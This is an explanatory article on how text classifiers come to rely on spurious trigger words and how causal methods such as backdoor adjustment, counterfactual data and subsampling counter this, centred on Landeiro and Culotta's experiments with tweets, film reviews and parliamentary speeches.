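# Counterfactual and causal-adjustment methods against spurious trigger words in text classifiers

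## How classifiers come to rely on single words, and what causal methods change

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or harmless for an online comment, or a diagnosis for a hospital note. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled, and they often pick up trigger cues, which are words, phrases or surface patterns that push the classifier towards one label regardless of context. For example, a successful director's name can push a review towards "positive" even when the reviewer hated the film. Such cues work on texts that resemble the training examples but can fail badly on other texts.

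Over the past decade, researchers have tried to weaken such cues with tools from causal inference, the part of statistics that separates cause and effect from correlation. Some methods adjust for a third variable that links a word to a label. Others train the classifier on edited copies of its texts, or estimate how much a word contributes on its own and subtract that from the prediction. Whether a gain on one benchmark carries over to other data depends on where the correlation came from and what the benchmark can detect.

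### Why training favours trigger cues

Training usually means choosing a classifier's parameters so that its average error on the labelled examples is as small as possible. With $n$ examples, each a text $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in this sum separates a word that expresses the label from a word that merely tends to appear alongside it. A pattern that gives the right label nine times out of ten lowers the average, and the tenth case costs little.

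In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. This kind of model gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of the words present. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights, but so did "spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews. "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, received a larger negative weight than "failure". Wang and Culotta count a correlation between a word and a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, and they leave that judgement to human annotators. Other correlations are spurious and need not hold outside the training data, for example in reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

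The link between a word and a label can vary across domains without being spurious. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that "boring" probably counts more against a book than against a kitchen appliance, yet in both cases the word is directly relevant to the reviewer's verdict.

The second example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The two datasets most used in research are SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MultiNLI (MNLI), which draws on several genres of text. For both, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A quick way to write a false one is to insert a negation. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo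 sticks, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for any of them.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well habits of this kind predict the label. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, while always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. But the classifier relied on many small cues, since none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI appears in more than 7.6% of the contradictions.

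Few training examples contradict the negation cue. In the MNLI training set described in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine a negation word with the label "entailment". A classifier could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

Classifiers can also rely on cues other than single words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined word overlap, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". But in the MNLI training data they counted 2,158 cases that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can fit about half of the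 exceptions by learning negation as a second cue.

In toxicity detection, the cues are often names of groups of people. Abusive comments often mention frequently harassed groups, so classifiers learn to treat the groups' names as signs of abuse. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that in a dataset released by Dixon and colleagues, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" are labeled toxic, as are 34.4% of the 202 containing "homosexual". The first toxicity model of Perspective API, a public service that scores comments, tended to give high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later version, built with bias mitigation, did better on the same artificial sentences but still showed some bias.

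These counts describe datasets, and a correlation in a dataset does not prove that a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) illustrate this in *UNMASK* with the word "never" in MNLI, where the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. They found that BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers fine-tune for such tasks, exploited cues for contradiction that the closely related RoBERTa did not, although both had trained on the same data.

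### Confounders, backdoor paths and the adjustment formula

Causal methods start from an account of how the correlation arose, usually written as a causal graph with a node for each variable and an arrow for each possible direct influence. An arrow only allows for an influence of unknown strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, because each one rules out a direct influence.

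A confounder is a variable that influences both the text and the label and so makes them correlate. In the Spielberg reviews, the confounder is the film, which accounts for both the director's name in the review and the reviewer's verdict. Feder and colleagues give two conditions for a spurious correlation. Some factor Z must be informative about both the text X and the label Y in the training data, and the dependence between Y and Z must not be guaranteed to hold in general. In SNLI and MNLI, the factor is presumably the writing habits of crowd workers, which the datasets don't record, and this limits which methods can be applied to them.

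In a causal graph, the path X ← Z → Y is called a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into X. It links X to Y through their common cause, Z. The term is unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data to control the model later.

Pearl uses the do-operator to express the relationship that remains between X and Y once backdoor paths are removed. The ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of y among cases where X happens to have the value x, while $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of y if someone set X to x from outside. Formally, one deletes the mechanism that normally determines X, fixes X at the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The two probabilities differ whenever an open backdoor path carries part of the correlation.

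An experiment would measure $P(y \mid do(x))$ directly. Without one, the backdoor criterion gives the conditions under which ordinary data suffice. A set of variables meets the criterion if

- no variable in the set is an effect of X, direct or indirect, and
- the set blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.

Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path that runs through it. A path through a common effect is already blocked, but holding the common effect fixed opens it. In Pearl's example, the outcomes of two independent coin flips become dependent once we learn that at least one coin came up tails. Adjusting for every available variable can therefore introduce new bias.

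If Z meets the criterion, then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

In words: find the probability of the label among texts with feature x, separately for each value of the confounder, and then average the results, weighting each value by how common it is overall. This is backdoor adjustment. It helps to set it beside the ordinary conditional probability, which breaks down in almost the same way:

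$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The adjustment only replaces $P(z \mid x)$ with $P(z)$. In the ordinary version, a word shifts the weights towards the people who tend to use it, which moves the prediction towards their typical label. The adjusted version uses the weights of the whole population, whatever the word.

In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) write the same formula for text, with x as the vector of all the words in a person's tweets. Few such vectors occur twice, so $P(y \mid x, z)$ has to come from a fitted model rather than from counts. Where someone lives affects their words, not the reverse, so the result is hardly the "effect" of the text on the label. In a longer study, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) say that they draw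 no causal conclusions and use the formula to make predictions more robust.

### A worked example with 1,000 users

One of their tasks is to predict from tweets whether a user lives in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Half of the 1,000 users are men and half are women. New York is home to 90% of the men and 10% of the women, and everyone else lives in Los Angeles. In both cities, 60% of women and 10% of men use a certain word.

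| | In New York | of whom use the word | In Los Angeles | of whom use the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (500) | 450 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Women (500) | 50 | 30 | 450 | 270 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 75 | 500 | 275 |

Of the word's 350 users, 75 live in New York, so P(New York | word) is 75/350, or 21%. A classifier that minimises average error would therefore treat the word as good evidence for Los Angeles. Within each gender, however, the word gives no information about location. Of the men who use it, 45 of 50 (90%) live in New York, the same share as among all men, and of the women who use it, 30 of 300 (10%) do, the same share as among all women. Adjusting for gender gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 50%, so the word no longer affects the prediction. The unadjusted figure is 21% because it weights the same two rates by the gender of the word's users, 300 of whom are women.

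Now take a rule that predicts Los Angeles for people who use the word and New York for people who do not. It is right about the 275 Angelenos who use the word and the 425 New Yorkers who do not, 700 people out of 1,000. Suppose the link between gender and city then reverses, so that 10% of the men and 90% of the women live in New York, while men and women use the word as often as before. The rule is now right about only 75 Angelenos and 225 New Yorkers, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 30%.

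This is what Landeiro and Culotta call confounding shift, where the relation between confounder and label, $P(y \mid z)$, differs between training and use. The adjusted value stays at 50% throughout (after the reversal the two rates swap places). But in the original population, an adjusted classifier with only this word to go on would score 50%, while the naive rule scores 70%. Adjustment helps if the shift occurs, or if the text contains better evidence, such as "brooklyn", that the classifier can use instead. It protects only against changes in $P(y \mid z)$. If the word became fashionable specifically among women in New York, the adjusted value would also be out of date.

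### Three places to intervene

A method can act on the training data, on the training objective or on the prediction step.

Changing the data means adding, removing or reweighting examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. The most direct tool is the counterfactual example, a text edited as little as possible to change one thing, either its label or a cue that should not matter. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is a training set that combines original texts with edited versions whose labels have flipped. Deleting examples can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and so predicts those labels instead. Feder and colleagues warn that people who rewrite examples can also introduce new cues, because those told to avoid negation may settle on some other shortcut.

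Methods that change the training objective add a penalty to the average loss and leave the texts unchanged. If edited pairs exist, the penalty can be the difference between the model's predictions for the two texts in a pair. If only the confounder is recorded, the penalty can instead discourage statistical dependence between the prediction and the confounder. The goal in both cases is counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction would have been the same if the given attribute of the text had been different. The form of independence to require depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Feder and colleagues note that invariance implies independence, but not the reverse.

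The two main options at the prediction step are backdoor adjustment and counterfactual inference. Backdoor adjustment fits $P(y \mid x, z)$ during training, which requires the value of the confounder $z$ for every training example. For each new text, it averages over the possible values of $z$, so the text's own value isn't needed. Counterfactual inference runs a trained model on an altered copy of the input, such as one with everything but the suspect word masked, and subtracts the result from the normal prediction. It requires no new training data, but someone has to decide which part of the model's output to attribute to the cue.

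### Six kinds of test

The strength of the evidence for any of these methods depends on how the method was tested. The kinds of test below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass. All but the first are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests in a broad sense, meaning that the test data come from a different source than the training data or were sampled differently.

A test set is usually a random part of the dataset, held out from training. It has the same distribution as the training data, including the same spurious correlations, so relying on them doesn't lower a model's score. McCoy and colleagues trained one BERT model on MNLI and another on MNLI plus examples that contradict the overlap rule. The two scored 84.1% and 84.4% on the MNLI test set, but on pairs built to expose reliance on the rule, the first was nearly always wrong and the second nearly always right.

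Splitting the same test set into groups reveals more. Wang and Culotta report results separately for sentences where a cue misleads, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. Worst-group accuracy summarizes this kind of result as the accuracy on the subgroup, defined by label and cue, where the classifier does worst. Gururangan and colleagues instead kept only the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. ESIM, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 85.8% on the whole SNLI test set and 71.3% on those examples.

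With **resampled data**, the experimenter draws training and test sets from one collection so that the confounder correlates with the label differently in each. For instance, Landeiro and Culotta can make 30% of the men in the training set New Yorkers and 90% of the men in the test set, while keeping the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers the same. This isolates the shift and lets them vary its size. But the experimenter knows in advance which variable will shift, and the method under test uses that information.

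Feder and colleagues distinguish two tests that compare a text with an edited copy. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a group, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that flips the true label and checks that the prediction flips too. A model that relies only on spurious features must fail the sensitivity test, since those features are identical in both texts. A good score means less when the same people, following the same instructions, also wrote the edits in the training data.

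**Challenge sets.** The best-known example in NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues generated from 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right label for half of the templates and the wrong label for the other half. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but on the pairs where the three versions of the rule fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, while guessing would give 50%. Among human readers, three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97% and crowd workers 76%, with errors spread evenly over both labels.

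A challenge set stops being a hard test once its patterns enter the training data. After training on 30,000 HANS-like examples, BERT scored 100% on all parts of HANS, but follow-up experiments were less encouraging. When McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences with a true entailment out of the extra training data and kept those without one, BERT's accuracy on the missing type fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The extra training had apparently introduced a new trigger cue, teaching the model that a passive premise means "no entailment". On a separate set of comparative sentences from another research group, the extra training raised accuracy on the difficult cases from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

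A model trained on MNLI can also be tested on a dataset that other people collected for the same task. Ravuru and Srivastava test theirs on SNLI and on ANLI, whose writers set out to fool existing models, as well as on HANS. Vocabulary, topics and labelling habits all change at once, so a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to any one cue. A good score can also mislead, because the people who wrote SNLI and MNLI followed much the same instructions, and a cue that came from those instructions will appear in both datasets.

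**A natural shift over time or place.** The last kind of test uses a change that nobody designed, such as running a hospital classifier on notes from a new hospital, or a political one on next year's speeches. Landeiro and Culotta use the Canadian parliament, where the task is to tell Liberals from Conservatives by their speeches and the confounder is whether the speaker's party governs. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so a perfect correlation between party and governing status reversed completely. Most natural shifts are milder. In tweets by members of the US Congress, the correlation between party and talk of healthcare differed between training and later test periods by between −0.1 and 0.4, whereas the resampled Twitter data included differences of up to 1.6 in either direction. A natural test may therefore lower a classifier's score less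 than HANS does, but it is harder in that the method's designers can't choose what changes.

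## Tweets, reviews and speeches: adjusting for a recorded attribute

The Canadian case predates the causal methods. In *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?*, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2010) wanted to recognise ideology from parliamentary speeches. They combined everything each member said in the 36th Parliament, between 1997 and 2000, into one document per member, and trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, on the words. In the English text of question period, when members put questions to ministers, it distinguished liberals from conservatives with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for always guessing "liberal".

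The words that best distinguished the parties had little to do with ideology. "Hon" and "member" were typical of Liberals, because a minister who answers a question addresses "the hon. member" who asked it. "Prime", as in Prime Minister, and "why" were typical of Conservatives. The Liberals were in government and answered questions from the Conservatives, who were in opposition. When Hirst and colleagues applied the classifier to the 39th Parliament, in which the Conservatives governed, its accuracy fell to 43.3%. New topics could explain a fall towards 55.8%, the accuracy of always guessing the larger side, but they could hardly explain why the classifier was wrong more often than right. Four of the ten words most typical of Liberals in the earlier Parliament were typical of Conservatives in the 39th.

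This confounder, who governed at the time, is known for every speech in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta built their method for confounders that are known during training.

### Training with the attribute, predicting without it

In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, brought backdoor adjustment to text classification, as far as they knew for the first time. Each training example consists of a text x, coded as the presence or absence of each word, a label y and a confounder z. In the simplest version y and z take the values 0 and 1. The algorithm has four steps:

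1. Append two features to every training text. If z = 0, the first has the value v and the second has the value 0. If z = 1, it is the other way round. The default for v is 1.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts y from the words and the two extra features together, with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding up their squares.
3. Count how common each value of z is in the training data. This gives p(z).
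4. For a new text, whose z is unknown, compute the probability of the label twice, once for each value of z, and average the two results with the weights p(z).

The fourth step applies the backdoor formula. Logistic regression is a convenient choice, but any classifier that outputs probabilities would work. The method adds two features to a model that already has thousands, so the extra computation is negligible compared with the work of recording z for the training data.

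Landeiro and Culotta make no causal claim in this paper either. They remark that it would be strange to say that using a word causes a person to belong to a class.

### How two features change thousands of weights

What goes wrong without z is easiest to see in a linear model. Landeiro and Culotta work through the textbook case in their 2018 study. Suppose that the label really depends on one word x and the confounder z, and that z is itself related to x:

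$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z + \varepsilon, \qquad z = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x + \tau$$

Regressing y on x without z gives the word a coefficient of $\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1$ instead of $\beta_1$. The difference, $\beta_2\delta_1$, is the omitted-variable bias. It is the product of the confounder's association with the label and its association with the word, so it is zero if either association is zero. In the invented population of 1,000 users, $\beta_1$ is 0, $\beta_2$ is 0.8 and $\delta_1$ is about −0.55, so the word gets a coefficient of −0.44 although it carries no information about the label within either gender.

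For logistic regression, the product is only a guide. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) shows that the change in a coefficient after adjustment combines the effect of removing confounding with the effect of a mathematical property of odds ratios, which can move the coefficient even when there is no confounding.

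Including z removes the bias only if the model attributes z's effect to z rather than to words correlated with it, which is not guaranteed when there are thousands of words. Landeiro and Culotta draw on the idea of weight undertraining from Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum's *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (2005). When a few features are highly predictive, the weights of many weaker ones can stay smaller than they should be. The standard example is an early self-driving system that trained on roads with a prominent ditch at the side, came to rely on the ditch, and drove badly where there was none. Sutton and colleagues train separate models on subsets of the features to avoid undertraining, but Landeiro and Culotta induce it deliberately. They add a highly predictive feature for gender so that words such as "makeup" and "bestie", which the model uses mainly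 as signs of gender, are undertrained.

The parameter v sets how strongly this happens, because of the L2 penalty. With v = 1, shifting the score by 2 for men takes a gender weight of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the penalty. A hundred gendered words in the same text can produce the same shift with weights of 0.02 each, which add only 0.04 in total. The penalty therefore favours spreading the gender effect across the word weights. With v = 10, a gender weight of 0.2 is enough, and it also adds 0.04. In general, multiplying the feature by v divides the penalty on a given shift by v². A large v thus lets the model condition on z properly, as the formula assumes.

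In the Twitter experiments described below, accuracy under a large shift was low and flat for v below 0.1, then rose, and levelled off from about v = 10, some 15 points higher. Landeiro and Culotta also offer a way to choose v automatically. It draws many pairs of samples from the training data, in which the confounder goes with the label to different degrees, trains on one sample of each pair and scores the model on the other. The procedure then picks the v with the largest value of

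$$\mu(F1_v) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\sigma(F1_v)$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation over all pairs. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that falls both when a classifier raises false alarms and when it misses true cases. With λ = 1 the procedure chose v = 10 on Twitter. A large λ, which gives more weight to average performance, led to v = 5, and a λ near zero, which gives more weight to stability, led to v = 50. The choice is only as good as the assumption behind the samples, namely that shifts of every size deserve attention.

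### What the averaging step does

The averaging in step 4 looks like the heart of the method, since it is the part taken from causal inference. In the model that Landeiro and Culotta fit, however, it does very little. Write s(x) for the text score, the sum of the weights of the words present plus a constant, and $a_z$ for the amount that the confounder features add when the confounder has the value z. The words and the confounder contribute separately, so

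$$p(y=1 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(s(x) + a_z\big)$$

where σ now stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and always rises with it. The adjusted prediction is

$$p_{\text{adj}}(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,\sigma\big(s(x) + a_z\big)$$

Every term in this sum rises with s(x), and the weights p(z) are the same for every text, so the sum rises with s(x) too. A text with a higher text score than another therefore has a higher adjusted probability, whatever the values of $a_z$ and p(z), and the ranking of texts depends only on the word weights.

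Averaging changes the probabilities. Suppose that in a balanced population $a_z$ is +2.2 for men and −2.2 for women, which corresponds to 90% and 10% New Yorkers. A text with a score of 0 gets 50% on average. A text with a score of 2 gets 99% if a man wrote it and 45% if a woman did, or 72% on average, while the text score alone would have given 88%. The average is closer to 50% because the gender is unknown. Averaging also determines the score at which the prediction switches from one city to the other. When both values of z are equally common, that score is $-(a_0 + a_1)/2$, halfway between the switching points of the gender-specific models.

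So the robustness to confounding shift must come from step 2, where including z during training changes the word weights. Averaging could reorder texts if the model had interactions, which would let a word count for more among men than among women. It could also reorder them under the unadjusted formula, because the weights p(z | x) vary from text to text.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) presents a method for neural networks that doesn't need the average. The method starts with a "bias-only" model that predicts the label from a known cue. It then trains a second model in combination with the first, so that repeating what the cue already explains does little to improve the combined prediction. Like the z features in the regression, the bias-only model accounts for the cue during training and is dropped at test time, when the second model predicts alone.

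### Twitter users and film reviews

For the Twitter task, Landeiro and Culotta collected about 466,000 tweets with coordinates in New York or Los Angeles over four days in June 2015. They filtered out likely bots, celebrities and marketing accounts, inferred gender from first names using US census data, and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets per user. They kept 6,000 users, with equal numbers of men and women in each city. They then drew training and test sets in which the share of New Yorkers among men ranged from 10% to 90%, so the correlation between gender and city could differ by up to 1.6 between training and test sets.

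They compared two strengths of adjustment, v = 1 and v = 10, with plain logistic regression and three other ways of using the confounder.

- *Subsampling* throws away training examples until all four combinations of label and confounder are equally common.
- *Matching* pairs each example with another that has the same confounder value but the opposite label, and trains the model to tell the two apart.
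- *Sum-out* trains one classifier to predict label and confounder jointly, then adds up the probabilities over the values of the confounder.

The table gives approximate differences in accuracy from the strong adjustment on Twitter, for differences in correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction.

| Method | Accuracy relative to v = 10, in points |
|---|---|
| Backdoor adjustment, v = 10 | 0 |
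| Subsampling | about the same |
| Backdoor adjustment, v = 1 | −15 |
| Plain logistic regression | −20 |
| Matching | −20 |
| Sum-out | down to −30 |

In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% with plain regression to 81% with the strong adjustment. With no shift, the strong adjustment was at most about 2 points worse than the best of the other methods, which is a small loss for anyone who expects a shift. The two versions of backdoor adjustment use the same averaging formula but end up 15 points apart. Most of the gain over plain regression therefore depends on how the penalty treats z, which is consistent with the argument about ranking.

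Sum-out did badly because it makes no adjustment. Adding up p(y, z | x) over z gives p(y | x), the same unadjusted probability that plain regression estimates directly. Landeiro and Culotta attribute its poor results to the number of parameters it must learn from limited data. It is less clear why matching brought no improvement, since gender cannot help to distinguish two people of the same gender.

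Subsampling did as well as the strong adjustment, without any causal formula. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) gives some of the theory behind this. It links training on data where label and attribute are uncorrelated to risk invariance, which means that a predictor's expected loss stays the same however strongly the attribute correlates with the label. Logit adjustment corrects a model's scores for how common each combination of label and attribute is. In the paper's experiments, applying it during training often comes close to risk invariance as well. A classifier with constant risk cannot benefit from a correlation that persists, so the paper proposes adapting the classifier at test time to the distribution it encounters.

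The drawback of subsampling is the amount of data it discards. In the invented population of 1,000 users, the two rare combinations make up 5% each, so equalising all four leaves 20% of the training set. The drawback was greater in the second experiment, where the task was to tell positive from negative reviews in a collection of 50,000 IMDb film reviews, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. About 18% of the films were, but only 5% of the positive reviews were about horror films. Subsampling scored around ten points below the other methods.

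Backdoor adjustment was again the most robust method on IMDb, but it had much less to correct because few reviews concerned horror films and the correlation could change by only about 0.7 in either direction. Across the Twitter and IMDb experiments, Landeiro and Culotta compared the strong adjustment with plain regression at 32 sizes of shift. The adjustment was significantly better at 19 and significantly worse at 8, with no clear difference at the other 5. These counts depend on which sizes the experimenters included, and they don't measure how often a shift of 1.0 occurs outside a resampled dataset.

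The weights of the fitted models show how adjustment works. Landeiro and Culotta inspected them for training data in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. Adjustment slightly reduced the weights of place words such as "brooklyn", "dodgers" and "freeway". It reduced the weights of "makeup", "leggings" and "bestie" almost to zero, and v = 10 brought them closer to zero than v = 1.

They also counted words that showed Simpson's paradox, where an association has one direction in the whole population and the opposite direction within every subgroup. For example, a word could be associated with New York in the full dataset but with Los Angeles among men and among women separately. As the correlation between gender and city approached its extremes, the share of such words among the roughly 22,000 features grew quickly for the other methods and stayed nearly constant for the strong adjustment. The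 strong adjustment thus shrinks weights that only reflect gender and also corrects the sign of some weights that gender had reversed.

### A change of government, and three years of tweets

In the Canadian Parliament data, elections caused the shift. Landeiro and Culotta started with all the training data from the 36th Parliament and added members of the 39th a few at a time. After each addition, they tested the classifier on other members of the 39th.

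At first, party (y) and governing status (z) coincide throughout the training data, so backdoor adjustment cannot separate their effects. A model that fitted these data perfectly could ignore the speech and give every government member a 100% probability of being Liberal and every opposition member 0%. Averaging over z would then give the same number for every text. The L2 penalty prevents such a perfect fit, but the training data still contain no evidence that could distinguish a Liberal word from a government word.

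With five members of the new Parliament in the training set, subsampling beat all the other methods by 5% to 15%, even though it trained on at most eight documents. Subsampling equalises the four combinations of party and government status. Two of these, Liberals in opposition and Conservatives in government, appear only in the new Parliament, and with five new members the smaller of the two has at most two examples. The other methods trained on those five members plus the entire old Parliament, and the old data did more harm than good. Once 58 new members were available, the strong adjustment overtook subsampling. In the end it was 1% ahead of subsampling and level with sum-out, and plain regression had caught up with subsampling. Landeiro and Culotta conclude that after an extreme and sudden shift it may be best to discard much of the older data until a modest number of new examples exist.

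Hirst and colleagues had already seen that mixing the two Parliaments helps. When they trained and tested on a mix of members who each sat in only one of the two, accuracy on question period was 81.7%, against a baseline of 51.9%. This was well above the accuracy from training on one Parliament and testing on the other, but below the accuracy within a single Parliament.

Landeiro and Culotta used tweets from the US Congress to look for gradual change. They collected 977,000 tweets, written between January 2013 and August 2016, from the accounts of 520 members. The task was to predict a member's party, and the confounder was whether a tweet contained a healthcare keyword. They trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on four-week periods from 2014 onwards. For each pair of training and test periods, no member appeared in both sets. They averaged the predictions for each member's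 tweets to get a single prediction for that member.

When the correlation between party and healthcare had not changed, plain regression had an F1 score of .785, and the adjusted model scored almost the same. When the correlation had changed by 0.4, the largest difference, plain regression fell to .64 and the adjusted model scored about 8 points higher, recovering a little more than half of the loss. The rest may come from other changes over the years, which adjusting for healthcare cannot correct. Across all periods, the adjusted model's median score was only slightly higher, though its scores varied less.

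This is the best evidence in the two studies that the method helps against a shift nobody designed, but the attribute is an odd confounder. Landeiro and Culotta compute it from the words of the tweet, so it is a property of the text rather than a separate cause of it. Party plausibly influences the choice of topic, but tweeting about healthcare does not make anyone a Democrat. Averaging over both values of z also means estimating how likely a party would be if a tweet full of healthcare keywords were not about healthcare. The backdoor criterion does not justify adjustment here. The gain comes from the weaker weights on healthcare words, which is all that the training step requires.

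### When the attribute is uncertain or missing

The experiments so far assume that every training example has a correct value for z. The Twitter data only approximate this, since gender is guessed from first names. In their 2017 study, Landeiro and Culotta measured how much such errors matter by switching the recorded gender of a growing share of training users. Gender and city were strongly correlated in the training data but only weakly in the test data. With correct values, adjustment raised F1 from .79 to .85, but this gain shrank quickly as errors accumulated. The results also became less stable, as the standard deviation of F1 across shifts rose from 0.028 without errors to 0.062 when 20% of the values were wrong. A similar experiment in the 2018 study started from a smaller gain, .78 to .82, and adjustment again lost much of its robustness.

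Errors in the confounder z weaken the adjustment in two ways. They reduce the observed correlation between z and the label, an effect called attenuation bias, so the model gives the confounder features less weight and relies more on the words. They also obscure the association between z and the words, which makes it harder for the model to identify which words to suppress.

The 2017 study addresses the common case in which z is not recorded, but a classifier can learn to predict it from a separate dataset. For instance, some people state their ethnicity in their online profiles, and a classifier trained on those profiles can predict it for everyone else. The simplest way to deal with prediction errors is to keep only the training examples for which this preliminary classifier is confident. This works poorly because a confidence threshold of 0.9 removes about half of the examples.

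The better remedy, correlation matching, first estimates how strongly the true z goes with the label. Let r′ be the correlation between the label and the predicted z. The estimate of the true correlation is

$$\hat r = r' \sqrt{1 + \frac{V_{ez}}{V_z}}$$

where $V_{ez}$ is the variance of the classifier's errors and $V_z$ the variance of z. Cross-validation on the separate dataset supplies the error variance, on the assumption that the classifier errs in much the same way on the new texts. The algorithm then flips individual predictions of z, trying to begin with those most likely to be wrong, as long as each flip brings the observed correlation closer to $\hat r$. If men in the data appear to live in New York less often than the estimate implies, for example, some New Yorkers whom the classifier took for women become men. Backdoor adjustment then proceeds as before.

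With a gender classifier that was wrong for about 20% of users, correlation matching raised the F1 of city prediction by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts. The results were comparable to those with the recorded gender. The flips also made the gender values more accurate, raising their F1 from .77 to .9 on average when the true correlation was 0.8.

The method depends heavily on the preliminary classifier. Landeiro and Culotta made that classifier progressively worse by adding errors to its training data, and measured how much the F1 for predicting the city varied over shifts of different sizes. Less variation means a more robust model.

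| F1 of the gender classifier | No correction | Confidence threshold | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| .784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| .702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| .645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| .557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

Correlation matching does more harm than leaving the errors alone when the classifier's F1 is below about .65. A classifier that weak gives a bad estimate of the correlation, and the algorithm then rewrites the data to fit that estimate.

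Results were weaker on a second task, predicting from tweets whether each of 4,084 users smokes, again with gender as the confounder. The best F1 was around .75, compared with about .9 on the city task. Correlation matching helped when the correlation was much stronger in the training data than in the test data, but its accuracy dropped under large shifts in the other direction. With no shift, correlation matching and adjustment with the recorded gender were both about 5 points worse than the competing methods, so the 2-point loss on the city task does not carry over to other tasks.

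The methods so far require knowing in advance which attribute to adjust for. *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification* (Landeiro, Tran and Culotta, 2019) removes that requirement. It uses a neural topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find topics that differ between the training and test data. Adversarial training then produces a classifier whose internal representation contains as little information as possible about those topics. The results were competitive with those for confounders known in advance, but the topic search needs texts from the new setting, which the original method does not. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) also addresses topics that act as unrecorded confounders, and tries to reduce the classifier's reliance on them during training.

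### Adjusting for an attribute that leaves no trace in the text

Landeiro and Culotta's experiments with Yelp reviews are evidence against adjusting for a recorded attribute as a precaution just because it correlates with the label. The task was to distinguish reviews with one or two stars from those with four or five, for businesses in Scotland and Wisconsin. Each experiment had two confounders, whose correlations with the label could change independently.

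With several confounders, the only change to the algorithm is that it averages over all combinations of their values. With m yes-or-no attributes there are $2^m$ combinations, and some may never occur in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta therefore suggest two alternatives to counting for estimating p(z), the probability of each combination. One treats the attributes as independent, and the other models them in pairs. They had only two attributes and thousands of reviews, so they used counts. In the additive model, the choice affects only the predicted probabilities and the switching point, not the ranking.

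In the first experiment, the confounders were the location of the business and whether it sold food or drink. Adjustment improved the F1 score of plain regression by up to 15% in relative terms and never lowered it by more than 2%. A later paper on reviews, *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024), uses a similar confounder, the domain a review comes from, but applies the adjustment formula to a learned representation of the text rather than to the words.

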